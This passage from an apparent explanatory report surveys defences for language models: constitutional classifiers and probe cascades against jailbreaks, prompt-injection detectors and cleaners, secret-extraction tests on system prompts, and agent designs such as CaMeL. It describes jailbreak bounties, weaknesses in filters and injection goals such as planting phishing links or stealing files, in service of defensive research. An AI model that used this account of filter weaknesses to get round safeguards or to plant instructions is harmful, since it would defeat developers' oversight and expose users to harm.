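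One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the application stops the answer.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreaks not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

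Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one universal jailbreak did turn up in a bounty programme for the first generation.

A filter also depends on the software that runs it. One attack on the prototype seemed to have beaten the classifiers, but it worked because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm. A filter also gives no protection where it is not switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for these chats for 11 months.

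### A cheaper filter that reads both sides

The first system judged the question and the answer separately, so it could miss answers that are recognisably harmful only when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. The single classifier roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks, but cost 50% more to run.

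To reduce the cost, they put a cheap filter in front of the expensive one. The cheap filter checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. It can afford many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. If $c_1$ is the cost of the cheap filter, $c_2$ the cost of the expensive one and $q$ the share of traffic that the first passes to the second, the average cost per exchange is

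$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

In an intermediate version, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $q$ was about 10%, so the average was $0.43\,c_2$. The final version uses a linear probe as the first filter. The probe reuses internal states that the model has already computed, so $c_1$ is close to zero, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The average is then about $0.055\,c_2$, an eighth of the intermediate version's average.

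A probe that works while the model is writing has to judge unfinished text, which makes it awkward to train. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. If every token gets the verdict on the whole answer as its label, the probe learns to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the tokens different weights in training. If $z_t$ is the probe's harm score at token $t$, averaged over the last few tokens, the weight is

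$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau$ at 1, a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating the opening paragraph as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

When the probe sends an exchange to the more compute-intensive classifier, the final score combines their scores with nearly equal weight. The combination did better than either alone, apparently because a probe inside the model and a classifier outside it tend to make different mistakes.

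The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
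| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model. The other improvements are less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. The drop in refusals is also smaller than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 and calls this an 87% drop. But the older design, as rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new rate is about a third lower.

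In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final system. But people may no longer be the strongest attackers. Experts outside the programme had already used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 an automated system could, within two days, match or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons on the company's production biology classifiers.

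### Filters on the newest models

Anthropic now relies on such filters when deciding who can use its strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so anyone can use it, but organisations have to apply to use Mythos.

When one of Fable's filters flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model. A false alarm therefore does less harm than if the system refused, since the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average when Fable 5 launched in June. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for single requests.

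At launch, the filters caught almost every biology question, as Anthropic intended. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests, which it calls the "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. In August it rewrote the biology constitution to spell out more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions. Professional work in areas such as virology still triggers the filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

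Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no attack success rate from before or after the change. This makes it hard to tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting a little more risk.

A filter can also be useful without blocking anything. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse just after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, 94% of the high-priority ones, and 1% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate would be high for a filter that refuses requests, but it is more tolerable when flagged conversations are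 queued for review. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

### Detecting or removing planted instructions

Prompt injections are harder to filter than content about weapons, because weapons filters can look for a dangerous subject, while a planted instruction may ask for something ordinary. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested two types of filter. Detectors reject a document if it seems to contain an injection, while input cleaners try to remove the injection and pass on the rest.

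The tests covered 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising reports and completing code, and the main comparison used the small model Qwen3-4B. The planted instructions tried to put false or unwanted content into the answer, such as a phishing link, an advertisement, a fake system error or a claim that the user's subscription had expired. One type of attack stated the request plainly, a second combined several well-known tricks, and a third used an attacking model to keep rewriting the text in response to the defence.

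| Defence | Type | Utility, no attack | Known tricks | Plain request | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Cleaner | 74% | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Cleaner | 63% | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Cleaner | 74% | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 55% | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 66% | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 72% | 22% | 27% | 79% |
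| Attention Tracker | Detector | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SecAlign++ | Training | 58% | 7% | 4% | 21% |

The last three columns give attack success. Attention Tracker, which looks for a shift in the model's attention, stopped nearly every attack, but only by rejecting most harmless documents too. Of the defences that left the model reasonably useful, SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta SecAlign, did best against the adaptive attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* had already found that input filters do badly against adaptive attackers, so the high rates in the last column are expected.

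Without a defence, the plain requests worked less often than the known tricks, but they did better than the tricks against PISanitizer, DataFilter and three of the four detectors. These filters seem to have learned to recognise typical attacks, which a polite request for an advertisement doesn't resemble.

Some planted text contains no instructions. Geng and colleagues put false information into documents that a model used to answer questions, and without a defence the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time. PIGuard left that rate unchanged. PISanitizer reduced it to 67% and DataSentinel to 44%, though DataSentinel also reduced utility somewhat. Attention Tracker reduced it to 1%, but left the model unable to answer any question, even without an attack. A filter that sees only the document cannot check whether a plausible statement is true.

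### A fixed rule for an exact secret

Some developers put passwords or access codes in the system prompt. Because the exact text to block is known, the application can compare every reply with the secret before sending it.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested this at the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets and turned off its built-in safety filters. A second copy of the model attacked it, making ten attempts per round and using the results to plan the next round. They counted a defence as broken when a reply scored at least 0.9 for leaked material, which in practice meant that it revealed all three secrets.

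| Defence | Broken in round |
|---|---|
| Checks on the input, by fixed rules and a model | 39 |
| Written security rules | 49 |
| Delimiters | 84 |
| Written order of priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| Fixed check on the output | Not in 500 rounds |

Every defence that relied on the model to keep the secrets eventually broke, and so did the checks on its input. A short test would not have revealed this. With security rules at the start and end of the prompt, only 0.4% of attacks leaked anything in the first 25 rounds, and those leaks were minor.

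Nothing leaked through the fixed check, which blocks any reply containing exact text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with the other defences, with 500 rounds in each run. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

But this result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers looked for leaks by searching for exact text, which is also how the check works. A reply that got past the check would therefore usually score zero as well. They acknowledge that both the check and their search would miss a secret that came out in an altered form. They don't report how often the check blocked harmless replies, which could matter because system prompts contain ordinary phrases as well as secrets.

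In the same paper, they also tested all the other defences together, without the output check. 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so none of these attacks revealed a complete one. The combination did far better than any of its parts, although the paper's main conclusion is that defences in the model fail.

Swept AI sells tools for testing and monitoring AI systems, and the paper recommends them. The paper's advice to enforce security in ordinary code is still sound, at least where the rule is exact. A password is unusually easy to match because it is a fixed string that nobody writes by accident. Dangerous chemistry and misleading summaries have no such string, so filters for them have to learn from examples. It is even simpler to keep the password out of the prompt and let a separate program use it, because the model can't reveal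 a password it hasn't received.

### Planning before reading: CaMeL

That precaution limits what the model knows, whereas CaMeL, the best-known design for agents, limits what untrusted text can make an agent do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Suppose the customer in Madrid asks an agent to send a signed contract to the address in the letter from Montreal.

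1. The first model, the planner, sees the customer's request and a list of tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program: find the letter, extract the address, fetch the contract, send the contract to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the letter but doesn't show it to the planner.
3. The second model reads the letter and returns an email address. This model has no tools.
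4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it. The address came from an outsider's letter, while the contract came from the customer's own files.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that the developer wrote in advance. The policy might let the contract go to anyone who already has access to it, or to an address that the customer typed. This address came from the letter, so the interpreter asks the customer to confirm it.

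If the letter also contains a planted instruction to send the customer's bank statements to a stranger, the second model may be completely fooled, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step that fetches bank statements. An attacker could still make the second model return the wrong address. The plan doesn't prevent that, so the customer's protection depends on the policy.

If the interpreter works correctly and the user's request is genuine, untrusted text can't add a new kind of action to the program, and no action that breaks the policy can run. This holds however the attacker words the text, so making hundreds of attempts doesn't help. Of all the defences for language models, this is probably the closest to a parameterised query, because untrusted text can supply values but not commands.

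The guarantee doesn't cover whether the values are true. If the customer asks for a summary of the letter, the second model may write a false one, and CaMeL will deliver it. The guarantee also depends on the policies. A policy that lets the agent email anything to anyone would give no protection. If a policy requires confirmation at every step, users may learn to approve without reading.

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with this guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. It tends to fail when the planner can't determine the next step without first reading something, as when a user asks an agent to carry out the requests in an email. Timing tests on AgentDojo showed that it can also be much slower.

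### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is one of a family of designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still affect |
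|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing the model decides |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads any outside text | The content of a step, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed form | The answer for that document |
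| Dual model | One model has tools, and another reads untrusted text | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | The values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The query, but not the final answer |

In the NCSC's example of a recruiter scoring CVs, one candidate's hidden sentence could lower everyone else's score if a single model reads all the CVs together. With map-reduce, the sentence can affect only that candidate's own score, though they may still get an interview they don't deserve.

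Each pattern gains security by giving up some flexibility. An action selector does little more than match a request in ordinary language to an action on a fixed list. That may be enough for a customer service bot that looks up orders or starts returns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and advise developers to build agents for particular jobs.

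### Do these designs suit open-ended agents?

Many of the agents people most want to use are general-purpose. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, has to read the code and the bug report before it can know which files to change. It often can't do the task if it must plan first, but if it is allowed to change its plan after reading, the text it has read can influence the plan again.

There is little evidence from 2026, and most of it is discouraging. The versions of CaMeL and Progent that Nguyen and colleagues adapted for command-line agents did little to stop attacks, though this reflects the difficulty of adapting such designs more than the quality of the originals.

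Input cleaners have a similar problem with open-ended tasks. Geng and colleagues tested them with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

| Defence | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 42% | 56% | 40% |
| PISanitizer | 63% | 7% | 43% | 7% |
| DataFilter | 68% | 8% | 25% | 3% |
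| PromptArmor | 38% | 6% | 6% | 1% |

On AgentDojo, two of the three cleaners helped agents complete more tasks. On AgentDyn, all three stopped most attacks but made the agents less useful. With DataFilter, which had done best of the three on AgentDojo, agents completed tasks at less than half the rate of undefended agents. One possible reason is that AgentDyn's open-ended tasks depend more on instructions the agent finds along the way, which a cleaner may remove.

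Writing the policies is another difficulty. Copty and colleagues point out that the guarantees of CaMeL and similar designs assume someone has already specified what the agent may do. This takes an afternoon for an agent with three tools, but a company with hundreds of agents needs a policy for each. They propose extracting each policy automatically from the organisation's rules, the agent's role and its configuration. The resulting profile lists the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, tools and data, and what it must never do. The same request can then be handled differently depending on the agent. For example, an agent that investigates security threats may analyse an attack, while one that handles travel has no reason to.

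They tested such profiles on more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo. A detector that used the profile to find runs where the agent had gone wrong had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.897 when it used the agent's raw configuration. Giving the profile to an input cleaner raised its rate of successful protection from 78% (the figure for DataFilter) to 85%. These gains are useful, but they come from judging an agent's behaviour better and don't guarantee protection. The method assumes that the documents behind the profile are genuine, but they may be incomplete or inconsistent, so the profile could also be wrong.

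Coarser limits may suit open-ended agents better because they don't require anyone to predict the agent's plan. Willison argues that data theft requires a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. A coding agent that works on a copy of a project, without passwords or an internet connection, can read any file in the copy but can't send the contents out. It also can't download a missing package, so the added security again prevents the agent from completing some tasks.

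### Which defence suits which harm

How well a filter or limit works depends mainly on where the harm happens. If the harm comes from an agent's action, the software can check that action first, but there may be no action to check when the harm is in the text itself.

| Harm | Filters | Limits on actions or data |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that helps someone build a weapon | Strong, though not perfect | No help, because the answer is the harm |
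| False or slanted summary | Weak when the planted text looks ordinary | Little help |
| Password revealed | A fixed rule stops exact copies | Complete protection if the model never has it |
| Private files sent to a stranger | Catch mainly familiar attacks | Strong if a policy controls who may receive them |
| Unwanted payment or deletion | Catch mainly familiar attacks | Strong if the action needs approval |
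| Hidden flaw added to software | Weak | Contain the damage until someone uses the software |

For the first harm, a developer has to rely on filters and refusal training. The two can work together, because the filter only needs to catch what the model fails to refuse. A subject such as chemical weapons is also narrow enough for a constitution to describe, though it would be much harder to write one that covers every harmful request.

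False summaries are the hardest case. All four attack goals in PIArena are of this kind, because a phishing link or a fake error message harms the user when they read it. CaMeL could stop the planted text from triggering an email, but it would still show the user the link. Training did better than most of the filters against these attacks, although the smaller Meta SecAlign model failed completely when reviewing long papers. For an important decision, such as whether to publish a paper or hire someone, a person may have to read the original.

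If an email falsely claims that the head of department has approved a refund, the model may accept the claim, but the application can still refuse to pay until it finds the approval in the department's own records.
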